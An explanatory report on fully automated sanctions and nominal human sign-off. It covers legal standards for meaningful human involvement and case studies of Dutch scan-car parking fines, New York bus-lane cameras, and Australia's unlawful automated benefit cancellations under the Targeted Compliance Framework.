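# Fully automated sanctions and nominal human review of enforcement decisions

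## What an automated sanction is and where a human can step in

A sanction is a fine, benefit cut, debt, suspension or other penalty that a public body or a company imposes on a person for an alleged breach of a rule. Officials once did all the work of imposing sanctions. Software now does much of it, and in some systems all of it, from spotting the breach to taking the money. A sanction is fully automated when it takes effect without anyone having considered the individual case. Human sign-off is the approval a person must give before a sanction proposed by software takes effect.

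An official asked to sign off on a sanction may read the file, call the taxpayer and drop the case, or may click through two hundred proposals in a morning. Sign-off that has little or no chance of changing the outcome is called nominal review, or rubber-stamping. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. To fall outside that category, a decision must meet the legal standard of meaningful human involvement. The UK Parliament wrote the phrase into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

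### From detection to appeal

In an invented example, tax returns are due on 31 March, and the law says the tax office may charge €100 for a late one unless the taxpayer had a reasonable excuse. Marta, a self-employed gardener, files on 9 April, after spending the last week of March and the first week of April in hospital. Her penalty goes through six stages, and a clerk, a program or the two together could do the work at each stage.

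| Stage | A person | Software | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a possible breach | A clerk ticks returns off a list after the deadline | A program compares every filing date with 31 March | The program lists late returns; a clerk strikes out those with an agreed extension |
| Identifying the person | A clerk looks up the name and address behind the file | A program matches the tax number to the population register | The program makes the match; a clerk sorts out the doubtful ones |
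| Deciding | An official reads the file and chooses whether to charge | A program charges €100 for every late return | The program proposes €100; an official accepts or refuses |
| Notifying | An official writes a letter | A program sends a standard notice to Marta's online mailbox | The program drafts the notice; an official adds the reasons |
| Collecting | An official telephones about the unpaid sum | A program takes €100 out of Marta's next refund | The program flags the arrears; an official agrees instalments |
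| Hearing a challenge | A second official reads Marta's objection and the hospital's letter | A program compares the objection with a list of accepted grounds | The program gathers the records; an official decides |

An office can combine these columns in any way, for example by using a program for the first five stages and a person for the last. Mistakes made in early stages carry through to later ones. If the program has matched Marta's tax number to the wrong address, an official who checks only the date and the amount will find both correct and send the notice to a stranger.

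When a person steps in also matters. Sign-off happens before the notice goes out. An appeal, meaning any later challenge from an objection to the tax office up to a court case, happens only if Marta makes one. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asks that a person be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still be changed. Designing the system or entering the data it uses does not count. Spot checks also fall short, since some decisions will go out without anyone having looked at them.

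### Who makes the decision

Three arrangements are possible at the deciding stage. In the first, the software decides alone. The program finds that 9 April is later than 31 March and issues the penalty without any official seeing Marta's case. In the second, the software proposes a penalty and fills in the amount, but the penalty waits in a queue and is not issued unless an official accepts it. In the third, the software supplies evidence and a person decides. The official gets the filing date and Marta's record, but no recommended outcome, and has to work out whether to charge anything. The ICO gives a workplace example of this third arrangement, in which a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning.

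There is no sharp line between approving a proposal and deciding on evidence. A flag that reads "late, no extension on file" looks like evidence, but an official who imposes a penalty for every such flag is effectively approving proposals.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw a clearer line around required approval by asking what happens when the person does nothing. If the process stops, the person is a "gate". If it continues, the person is a "switch", who can redirect the process but isn't necessary to it. Suppose the tax office gives an official 48 hours to veto each penalty before it goes out. She is a switch, and any penalty she never opens is a fully automated sanction. A colleague whose approval the system requires is a gate, even though his screen may look just like hers.

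Baum and Laux also argue that the gate is not always the safer design. Someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgment, provides no oversight, while a well-prepared person at a switch may protect people better. The argument is conceptual and not backed by measurements, but it gives a reason to ask more than whether a human was present.

### Fixed rules and learned patterns

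The program that penalised Marta applies a deadline and an amount that somebody set in advance, and these are the same for everyone. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, places this kind of software at one end of a range, giving the example of a system that calculates a payment from a formula in legislation. Systems that use machine learning to make predictions are towards the other end.

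A learning system needs examples instead of rules. The tax office might give it 200,000 old returns, each marked honest or fraudulent, and the system would work out which features tended to go with fraud and use them to score new returns. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, contrasts this with the "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s, which relied on experts to supply the knowledge. That was slow and expensive, and the resulting rules often fitted real life badly. Learning from examples avoids that work, but the system also picks up whatever was wrong with the examples. In the 1980s, a British medical school's program that had learned from past admissions turned out to discriminate against women and people with an immigrant background.

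A reviewer can redo the comparison of 9 April with 31 March in her head, but she can't redo a fraud score. If the score looks odd, she may have no way to tell whether the system has found signs of fraud or made a mistake.

Legal texts often separate them too, though not always clearly. Under the ICO's draft, a system that only applies a rule a human has already set, such as a shop's terminal that rejects certain payment cards, is not making a decision of its own. The draft also lists penalties and fines among the decisions that have a legal effect on a person. A flat late-filing penalty is hard to classify under these two passages. It affects Marta's legal position, but one could argue that the program evaluates nothing about her. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) warns departments preparing new laws that using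 artificial intelligence raises additional considerations about ethics and guardrails. But it mainly distinguishes decisions on objective criteria from decisions that call for judgement, whatever the technology.

Discretion is the legal power to choose between outcomes in a case, including the power not to impose a sanction. The Commonwealth Ombudsman lists signs of it in a statute: the word "may", a choice between several options, or a broad standard such as "the public interest". Facts alone do not settle a case that involves discretion, because the decision-maker has to choose how much weight to give each of them. Marta's tax law has two of these signs, since the office "may" charge her and somebody has to judge what excuse is reasonable. A program that charges €100 for every late return therefore removes a choice that the legislature put there, even though it gets every date right.

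### What a reviewer needs in order to say no

Suppose the office does ask an official to approve Marta's penalty. Whether the official can change anything depends first on what she can see. If her screen shows only the deadline and the filing date, the two facts the program used, she can only repeat the program's comparison. She also needs the hospital letter, or at least a way to ask whether there is one. July 2025 guidance from the Dutch data protection authority requires assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

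She also needs time. An official who must review 400 proposals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, enough to read a date but not to telephone a hospital. The Dutch authority raised this problem when it consulted on its guidance. An employee who is short of time or faces an unclear system can affect the outcome of the decision, according to Privacy-Web's notice *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming*.

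A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) use the term "pseudo-options" for cases where a person only seems able to influence a system, such as a stop button that doesn't work. An office equivalent would be a "reject" button that sends Marta's case back to the queue, where the program proposes the same penalty the next morning.

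Finally, officials must be able to refuse without suffering for it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a paper on human oversight in 2025. A summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), includes the condition that operators can act independently "without fear of repercussions". Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that even having to file a report after every override may lead people to let a bad output stand when they doubt they could justify the change. But they also think that having to answer for one's decisions can make a person more attentive.

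An outsider can learn little about these conditions from a public register of algorithms. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined the entry for Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefits. The register states that the caseworker has the final say. A participant in the study pointed out that it could not show whether caseworkers were short of time, or had to write a justification for quality-assurance staff whenever they departed from Avola's recommendation. The participant was interpreting the entry, and nobody measured how the caseworkers behaved. But the concern is common in this literature. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of oversight that gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do it.

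An official with all four things may still approve Marta's penalty because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to prefer it over contrary evidence. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is especially likely when a system works well, because a sensible person then turns her attention to something else.

Two measures help distinguish a working review from a nominal one. The override rate is the share of proposed sanctions that reviewers reject or change. The catch rate is the share of wrongly proposed sanctions that they stop. If an official receives 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, and rejects 20, of which 10 were wrong, her override rate is 2 per cent and her catch rate is 20 per cent. Her other 10 rejections let off people who should have been sanctioned. In practice, nobody knows in advance which proposals are wrong, so an office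 can test whether reviewers notice errors by placing seeded cases, which have a known correct answer, among the real ones.

### Why agencies automate and why laws ask for a person

Volume and cost are the first reasons to automate sanctions. If Marta is one of 300,000 late filers and an official spends ten minutes on each, the office needs 50,000 hours of work, or about 30 full-time staff for a year. A program can process all the cases overnight. If an official instead spent 30 seconds signing off each case, the work would take 2,500 hours, or less than two full-time staff for a year, and the office could state that a person had approved every penalty. These numbers are invented, but they show why nominal review is a tempting compromise.

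Agencies have a better argument that automation treats people equally. One official might excuse Marta while another penalises her neighbour, who has the same hospital letter. The Commonwealth Ombudsman lists consistency and efficiency among the benefits of a well-designed system.

Consistency is harmful when the rule is wrong. A clerk who misremembers a deadline harms the people whose files she handles, but a program with the wrong date penalises everyone it processes until somebody notices. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the risks of automation. Discretion is another reason to involve a person. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* reported in 2025 that software in Australia had cancelled welfare recipients' income support without anyone considering their circumstances. Sterz and colleagues record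 the hope that people judge unusual cases better than software does, along with critics' reply that organisations often buy such systems to improve on human judgement and then appoint humans to catch the systems' errors.

The remaining reason is responsibility. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel says that legislation letting a system make decisions must nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility for them. The law usually treats the decisions as that person's own. The nominee may be a minister or department head who will never open Marta's file, so a sanction can be fully automated even when a human is responsible for it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) explains why naming a responsible person may not satisfy the people who pay the penalties. Abiri argues that, besides accuracy, they want reasons they can follow and a way to challenge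 the result, and that without these even a correct decision looks arbitrary to them.

The rest of this report covers the legal question of whether a machine may punish on its own, and the empirical question of whether human involvement, where the law requires it, changes who gets punished.

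## Traffic and parking fines from camera to notice

The tax office in Marta's case knew from the start whose return was late. To issue a parking fine, a city first has to find the car, check whether anyone has paid for the space and work out whom to bill. Cameras and software now handle most of these steps, and a person often approves the fine before it goes out.

The Dutch data protection authority described one such process in *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026), a study of scan cars, which use cameras to check whether drivers have paid to park. In late 2024 it sent questions to ten municipalities, nine of which used scan cars and answered. It also spoke to suppliers, ombudsmen and an interest group. At least 40 Dutch municipalities now use the cars. Utrecht, the earliest on the authority's list, began in 2009.

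### From number plate to posted notice

Scan cars depend on digital payment. Dutch parking officers used to walk the streets and look for a paper ticket behind each windscreen. Once drivers began to register their number plates when they paid, proof of payment moved into a database, and an officer could look up a plate on a handheld device. A scan car does the same lookup as it drives past. One supplier told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that its car can check 1,200 vehicles an hour.

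Some municipalities also use planning software to spread the scan cars over their districts, although the enforcement team always sets the exact route. Several use past fines to identify places where fewer people pay, such as busy shopping streets, and send the cars there more often. The authority warns that this can lead to uneven checks and indirect discrimination. Suppliers say they also set a minimum number of checks for every district, which keeps recent data coming in from all of them.

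The driver of the scan car switches the cameras on and off with paddles on the steering wheel so that they don't photograph oncoming traffic. Recognition software turns the picture of each plate into text, and other software blurs passers-by. A computer in the car then searches for the plate in the National Parking Register, the Dutch vehicle authority's database of permits and one-off payments. The system deletes the photographs and data if it finds a valid parking right, and otherwise sends the plate and the surrounding images to the municipality or its contractor. Local rules can add a delay. In Breda, drivers have ten minutes to pay after the car has taken its photograph, according to the council's *Parking checks by scan cars*.

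A plate may be missing from the register because the driver didn't pay or entered the wrong plate in the parking app. The municipality may have failed to save a resident's new plate, or the payment system may have been down for an update when the scan car came by. The driver may also have had a legitimate reason not to pay. The lookup gives the same result in all these cases, so the reviewer has to tell them apart.

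All nine municipalities told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that a person assesses the case after the lookup. They organise this in three ways.

| Review model | What happens after the lookup | Municipalities |
|---|---|---|
| Fully remote | An officer in an office looks at the images and issues or drops the fine | 4 |
| Hybrid | An officer in an office decides the clear cases and sends a colleague to the car in doubtful ones | 3 |
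| Always on site | An officer receives an alert, goes to the car and decides there | 2 |

These counts come from the study's main text. An annex instead lists five of the same nine municipalities as reviewing fully remotely and four as sending an officer when the situation is unclear. A note to another table supports the main text by describing two municipalities where the scan car only preselects cars and an officer imposes the fine in person. On either count, about half of the municipalities never send anyone to look at the car.

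Remote reviewers work in a closed office and are not allowed to take the work home, because the images are confidential. The screen shows several photographs and the plate as the software read it. Often it also shows the colour and model registered for that plate, and its history of parking or fines. The reviewer then decides whether to issue a fine, and clicking "yes" issues it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this reviewer is a gate, because no fine goes out without that click.

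One municipality reported that its on-site officer inspects the parked car independently of the scan result, checks the register again and only then decides. The second check can catch a payment that had not yet reached the register when the scan car passed, and the officer can look at the car from every side.

A paper ticket under the windscreen wiper usually reaches the driver the same day. A scan-car fine arrives days later, by post or in the government's online mailbox. Until then the driver doesn't know anything is wrong, and the scan car may already have come back. One resident received nine wrong fines and a wheel clamp within a short time after the municipality failed to properly store the new plate number the resident had given it. People in such cases have to object to every fine separately. Some municipalities now cap the number of fines a car can receive in a day or a week. The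 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites a report by the broadcaster NOS that people who get their fines only digitally are twice as likely to receive a payment reminder.

When the authority asked, none of the nine municipalities mentioned the scan car in their notices, and most did not tell drivers they could request the photographs. This makes some mistakes hard to recognise. The software can misread someone else's dented plate as yours, for example, and you are fined for a street you have never visited. You may not suspect a misreading if the notice doesn't say that software read the plate.

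### What the photographs leave out

Number-plate recognition is generally accurate, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks municipalities wrongly treat this as a measure of the accuracy of the whole process. Many of the wrong fines in the study concern cars whose plates the software read correctly. The register showed no parking right for these cars, but their drivers were entitled to be there without one.

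Loading and unloading is the standard example. A driver carrying boxes into a shop may be exempt from paying. The scan car takes still photographs as it passes, when the driver may be indoors and the boot closed. An officer on foot can walk round the car, wait a minute or speak to the driver when she comes out. The remote reviewer has only the photographs, in which an empty parked car looks the same whether its driver is unloading or having lunch. Drivers who stop to wait for a passenger have the same problem.

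Disabled drivers face a different gap in the record. Their permit is a paper card displayed behind the windscreen. It belongs to a person who may travel in different cars, so the register doesn't link it to a plate by default. The lookup finds nothing, and the permit holder depends on the reviewer to spot the card in a photograph. If the card is out of view, the reviewer has no other sign of the permit. Parking rules for permit holders also vary by municipality. An app introduced in 2024 lets holders link the permit to as many as three plates, which would let the software find the exemption. To use it, they need DigiD, the Dutch government's digital login, and enough skill with a phone.

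The extra information on the reviewer's screen helps mainly with misread plates, the kind of error the software makes least often. If the car in the photograph has a different colour or make from the one registered for the plate, the reviewer knows that the software may have misread it. The reviewer has no similar comparison for checking whether a vehicle was loading.

The officers' employers set no time limit, but the work goes fast. The local broadcaster AT5 reported that officers judge tens of images a minute, a figure the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens repeats without having measured it. At 30 images a minute, each image gets two seconds. One case can involve several photographs, so the time per case may be longer. Even so, at that pace a reviewer can do little more than confirm that the picture shows a parked car with a readable plate.

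The hybrid model lets the reviewer send someone to the car, but this helps only if she has doubts, and a photograph that shows no sign of unloading gives her no reason to doubt. The authority adds that automation bias can make this worse, since officers who trust the system may not notice that it has given them too little information to judge.

When the study came out, a spokesperson for the authority urged municipalities to have people check the software's reports, according to AutoWeek's *Scanauto’s leggen massaal onterechte boetes op*. People were already doing this in all nine municipalities. The study more usefully recommends giving reviewers information that the scan car cannot collect and sending officers to the parked car more often.

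### How many of the fines are wrong

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives these national estimates, based on figures for 2024.

| | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Scans | 250 to 375 million |
| Fines | 3 to 5 million |
| Objections | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| Upheld objections | 300,000 to 450,000 |
| Charges to motorists | €250 to €375 million |

The authority took the number of scans from several existing sources and derived the other figures from its survey. The municipalities in the study issued about 1.2 million fines in 2024. The authority scaled this up by population to the 40 largest municipalities, assuming that these are largely the ones with scan cars. A note under its table gives a different basis for the fines and objections, namely a figure reported by one of the four largest cities, with a margin of about 20 per cent.

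Either method may make the totals too high. The nine municipalities in the sample include two of the country's four largest cities but only a few of the others, so the sample's number of fines per head is probably above the average for the 40 municipalities. The number of fines issued each year equals 55 and 80 per cent of the population in the two large cities, and between 5 and about 40 per cent in five medium-sized municipalities. The estimate also leaves out smaller places that have scan cars, such as Harlingen and Zandvoort, which are both on the authority's own list, and this omission lowers the totals.

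The share of wrong fines doesn't depend on the scaling. In the survey data, municipalities cancelled about 10 per cent of scan-car fines after an objection. Some people pay a wrong fine without objecting, so the authority expects the true share to be higher, but it cannot say by how much. In an illustration based on the municipalities' average figures, 1,000 scans lead to 11 fines, two objections and one cancelled fine. The authority then supposes that one more of the 11 fines was wrong but unchallenged. It puts the resulting share of wrong fines at 15 per cent, although two in 11 is about 18 per cent.

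That additional wrong fine is an assumption. A municipality could replace it with a measurement by investigating a sample of uncontested fines, which the authority points out is the only way to find out. Only one of the nine reported having audited its scan cars both internally and externally.

The 10 per cent figure may also overstate the number of mistakes. For some municipalities, the count of upheld objections includes fines cancelled for reasons other than a mistake. If a city lets off a resident who forgot to renew her permit, that may count as a successful objection even though the software and the reviewer both had the facts right. The share of fines that should never have gone out could therefore be somewhat below 10 per cent or well above it, depending on how many people pay without protest, so I would not treat "more than 10 per cent" as a measured error rate.

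 The figure is an informed estimate.

Objections often succeed. The authority put the success rate at 40 to 62 per cent, according to Blik op Nieuws' *AP*. NOS asked four large cities for their own figures, which LINDA.'s *Aanvechten parkeerboete scanauto werkt* reports as 75 per cent in Utrecht and Rotterdam, 66 per cent in Amsterdam and 37 per cent in The Hague. These rates don't show what share of all fines are wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to object. The rates are also easy to misread. DutchNews, in *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026), presented the 40 to 62 per cent as the share of motorists who "stay the course" and get the fine annulled.

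It is still unknown whether scan cars make more mistakes than officers on foot. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens writes that its data were too incomplete for a comparison, but concludes that scan cars sharply increase the share of wrong fines. Its evidence supports the weaker claim that a municipality checking many more cars will issue more wrong fines even if its error rate stays the same, and that a driver whose plate is wrongly recorded will receive more of them.

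The study also doesn't show how much the reviewers contribute. It doesn't compare wrong fines across the three review models, so it cannot show that on-site checks prevent mistakes, though they plausibly do. It doesn't give an override rate either. Municipalities could ask for one, since the study's sample list of reporting requirements for contractors includes the number of follow-ups needed to produce one fine. Without such numbers, nobody can tell how many errors the reviewers stopped. In the municipalities studied, though, a person had approved the fines that were later overturned.

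### New York's bus cameras

New York's reviewers missed a different kind of error. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's buses, launched its Automated Camera Enforcement programme in June 2024. Cameras on the buses record vehicles that double-park or block bus lanes and stops. Once cameras on more than one bus capture a violation, the system sends video, images, and the licence plate, location and time to the city's Department of Transportation, where city employees review them, according to the MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement Fines Begin Friday, June 12*.

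Cameras have largely replaced police officers in ticketing bus lane and bus stop violations. They issued 76.4 per cent of the city's tickets for these violations across 2023 and 2024, and 93 per cent in December 2024, as Streetsblog NYC reported in *ACE in the Hole* (2025). The MTA credits the cameras with making buses 5 per cent faster and reducing collisions by 20 per cent on the routes that have them, according to The Public's Radio's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*.

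Alaniz (2024) reported in *AI Cameras Mistakenly Issued 3,800 Parking Tickets* that the cameras produced about 3,800 wrong tickets during the 2024 expansion, including nearly 900 for legally parked cars. The MTA said it had not programmed the cameras properly for two routes. The system ticketed legally parked cars on one route and issued tickets on the other before full enforcement had begun.

Many owners of legally parked cars received photographs that showed they had done nothing wrong, so the reviewers apparently had the evidence and approved the tickets anyway. On the route where enforcement had not started, a ticket could be invalid even if the photograph was accurate. To catch that error, a reviewer would have needed to know the route's start date, however long they spent on the photograph.

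The city's automated cameras, including those for speeding and red lights, issue more than 40,000 violations a day, and the Department of Transportation says that a person reviews every one. It declined to tell NBC New York how many employees do this or how they missed the mistaken tickets. The number of employees would give a rough idea of how long each review lasts. Reviewing 40,000 violations would take about 42 eight-hour shifts a day at 30 seconds each, or about seven at five seconds each.

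The 3,800 tickets do not give an error rate comparable to the Dutch figure, because they are the mistakes traced to two faulty configurations and the published accounts do not relate them to the number of tickets issued on the same routes. The MTA said it had corrected the software and reversed all 3,800 tickets, and was refunding anyone who had paid. Such a configuration error is easier to fix than a missed disabled permit because, once someone finds the cause, the agency can identify every affected ticket at once.

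### Who has to pay

A photograph of a number plate identifies a vehicle but not the person who parked it, and the car is often empty. If the law punished only the driver, an official would have to find out who that was, perhaps by writing to the owner and waiting for an answer. Owner liability avoids this by making the registered owner liable for the breach, whoever was driving. A program can then identify the liable person instantly by searching the vehicle register.

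The driver's identity matters little in the Dutch process, which is built around number plates. The software blurs people in the images, and the reviewer can still decide because the question is whether the plate had a parking right. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the car's owner receives the fine and has to contest it.

New York's penalties also follow the vehicle. A first bus-camera violation costs $50, and the fine rises by $50 for each further violation within 12 months, up to $250, according to the City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations*. The page describes the driver as the one who pays, but violations are counted by vehicle. If two sisters share a car and each stops in a bus lane for the first time, one in March and the other in June, the second ticket is for $100.

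This convenience has a drawback when the facts are in dispute. The owner receives the notice days later and may not have been there. She may not know whether her brother was unloading a washing machine or had simply not paid, and she has to ask him before she can object.

### Whose decision it is

A Dutch parking fine is legally an additional tax assessment, made up of the unpaid parking tax and a charge for the cost of enforcement. The charge is capped nationally at €78.80, and municipalities may not profit from it. The same scan car can also record offences that carry a different sanction. In September 2025 Rotterdam began a trial in which scan cars also detect vehicles parked on the pavement. That is a traffic offence, so the fine comes from the Central Judicial Collection Agency, a national body, rather than the city.

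The person who presses the button need not work for the municipality. Dutch administrative law allows a municipality to authorise a contractor to impose parking fines, collect them and handle objections in its name. Six of the nine municipalities in the study had outsourced all three tasks. The decision is still legally the municipality's. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that municipalities partly lose control over important safeguards but remain responsible for the results. One company sometimes handles the whole process, so it may issue a fine and then judge the objection to it.

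On the day the study became public, the Dutch MP Schilder (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Schilder*, asked the government whether such a high error rate called for compulsory human checks before a fine goes out. The interior minister, Heerma (2026), in *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder*, answered in June that the municipalities in the study already had a person assess each case, so human checks do not rule out mistakes. He also noted that the GDPR in principle forbids fully automated decisions.

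His answer shows why requiring only human sign-off is weak, since every municipality in the study would have met that requirement. But Heerma proposed no national standard for what the reviewer must see or do. He called parking enforcement a local matter, said he did not know which municipalities used scan cars, and left it to them to reduce the errors. The association of Dutch municipalities told AutoWeek that it knew about the mistakes and that it does not supervise its members.

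## Benefit cuts and debts issued by computer

A wrong benefit decision can do far more damage than a wrong parking fine, because it can take away the money a person lives on or make them repay money they never owed. Since 2013, public bodies in Australia, the US state of Michigan and the UK have used software to make benefit decisions, and later had to undo many of them. Australia's most recent case is the most useful for judging human involvement, because officials spoke to people before the software cancelled their payments.

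### A choice missing from the software

Australians on unemployment benefits must apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks, which the government calls mutual obligations. Since July 2018 it has enforced them through the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), a series of escalating penalties that relies on a largely automated computer system. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on financial penalties. Outsourced employment services providers deal with most job seekers and record when they miss a task.

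A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After three demerits the provider interviews her, and after five Services Australia assesses whether she can do what her plan requires. If it finds that she can, she enters the "Penalty Zone". There, a first failure without a reasonable excuse costs her one week's payment, and a second costs her two. After a third, she loses the payment altogether and has to wait four weeks and apply again. A job seeker who lives with a partner and receives A$715.10 a fortnight would lose at least A$1,430.20 from this third penalty.

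Until 2022 the law required officials at this last step to cancel the payment if a job seeker had failed persistently and had no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that an amendment replaced "must" with "may" from 8 April 2022. Officials now also had to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

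Nobody added this question to the software. Once an official recorded that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse, the system cancelled the payment immediately, as it had before the amendment. Officials didn't consider the question either. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the agencies made 985 such cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024, affecting 964 people. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

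Suppose a job seeker named Dean, who is in the Penalty Zone, oversleeps and arrives five hours late for a nine o'clock appointment. The official who calls him reasonably decides that oversleeping is no excuse. Under the amended law, she should then ask whether four weeks without income is a fitting penalty. But she has already cancelled his payment by recording her first decision.

In the same period, these Services Australia officials investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27 per cent of them, or about 4,900, after talking to the job seeker. A medical condition explained 21 per cent of the rejections, and confusion about the requirement another 21 per cent. In 7 per cent there had been no failure, for example because nobody had properly notified the job seeker.

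The override rate of 27 per cent, which would normally suggest a working review, measures only how often officials accepted an excuse or found that there had been no failure. Officials never considered whether to cancel the payment of someone without an excuse, so the override rate for that decision was effectively zero. An agency that reports one override rate for a whole process can therefore hide a step at which nobody exercises judgment. The cancellations don't quite fit the definition of a fully automated sanction, because an official had considered each case, although not the part in which the law gave her a choice.

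### Why the checks missed it

The fault began with a misunderstanding inside DEWR. When its policy staff commissioned the amendment, they thought the department's lawyers knew that software carried out the cancellations. The lawyers thought the policy staff understood the new wording, which the lawyers later said was "never designed to support automation of decisions". The policy staff saw the amendment as bringing the law into line with existing practice, so they planned no changes to the system.

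Services Australia nearly caught the problem. In April 2021, about a month before the bill reached Parliament, its staff read a draft, asked DEWR what removing "must" would change, and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill would support existing processes and that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its own work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman saw no evidence that Services Australia raised the matter again.

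Once the law was in force, the agencies' quality checks also relied on the assumption that the automatic cancellations were lawful. DEWR's reviewers checked whether individual demerits and assessments were correct. Its IT testers compared the system with its business rules, the written instructions for what the program should do. The Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had compared the system with the Act. Services Australia had a process for checking decisions against legislation, but its staff believed the automatic cancellations were lawful, so they had no reason to flag them. A separate team investigated cases with serious consequences for a customer, but it looked for signs of poor administration, which a cancellation that followed the normal procedure would not have shown.

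Seeded cases could have failed in the same way. If a tester had used the business rules to set the expected answer for Dean's file, that answer would have been "cancel", and both the official and the software would have passed. The test can reveal this kind of fault only if somebody first checks the expected answers against the law.

Ordinary programming errors were easier to find because the program was departing from its rules, and DEWR's own staff discovered them. Separate faults between 2018 and 2024 led to wrong penalties for 1,326 people, and 1,280 of them received a total of A$1.23 million in compensation, according to Power to Persuade's *The TCF is a serious failure of public administration*. In some of these cases, the program kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long. Staff identified the first error in April 2020, but DEWR did not release a fix until 2023, and that fix caused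 another error that affected 73 people.

The missing discretion went unnoticed for about 17 months. Outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter then raised it, but the cancellations continued for almost ten more months.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers alert DEWR to the possible problem |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR's Secretary, its most senior official, pauses the cancellations without announcing it |
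| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff brief the Ombudsman |
| 26 February 2025 | The Secretary tells a Senate committee that the problem may have affected 964 people |
| 5 June 2025 | DEWR begins contacting the people affected |

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused the cancellations as soon as it heard of the risk, but he concluded that it knew enough to pause them once it had the draft advice in March 2024. By waiting, DEWR left job seekers to bear the harm if the lawyers were right. In February 2025, Services Australia sent a letter warning that another failure could lead to cancellation, although DEWR had stopped such cancellations in July 2024.

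### The further 45 and a much larger estimate

After the July pause, the system cancelled the payments of another 45 people under a different provision, which applies when someone with a suspended payment fails to "reconnect" (get back in touch) within four weeks. DEWR did not pause those decisions until 24 September 2024. Information Age added the two groups and reported that the department had illegally cancelled the benefits of 1,009 people. The Ombudsman wrote that the 45 should not have received automated cancellations, but his formal finding of unlawfulness covers only the provision that affected the other 964.

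The reconnection rule matters because it affects far more people. Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy organisation, estimates that about 310,000 people had their payments unlawfully cancelled between 2020 and 2024, as The Point (2026) reported. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) says in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully operated* that, before the pause, the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year under the rules it has since brought back. Four years at that rate would be about 320,000 cancellations, so the 310,000 estimate seems to depend on a legal argument that nearly all of them were unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman noted concerns about the reconnection rule in his second report but did not decide the legal question.

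### Putting the cancellations right

DEWR chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion lawfully. Its reviewers therefore had to work out, up to three years later, what an official would have decided in cases where nobody had made a decision.

By 1 December 2025 the reviewers had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people. This is the best available evidence of how much the missing judgment mattered. On the department's own assessment, about two-thirds of the people affected should have kept their payments. The reviewers often had only old and incomplete records, and they may have given people the benefit of the doubt because they knew the agencies had made a mistake. Even so, the error seems to have changed the outcome for many people.

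By the same date, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each, or roughly four weeks of benefit. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees after losing the benefit had to make another claim.

In his second report, published in December 2025, the Ombudsman called this approach unfair. The agencies had made the error, but job seekers had to find old records to prove their losses. DEWR's first letter didn't tell them when or why the cancellation had happened. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have invited people to describe all their losses, including stress, before it decided how much to pay.

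First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected but only 16 per cent of people using the government's employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty reading. The program cancelled the payment of everyone who reached the last step without an accepted excuse, so the difference probably arose earlier, in who received demerits and whose excuses officials accepted.

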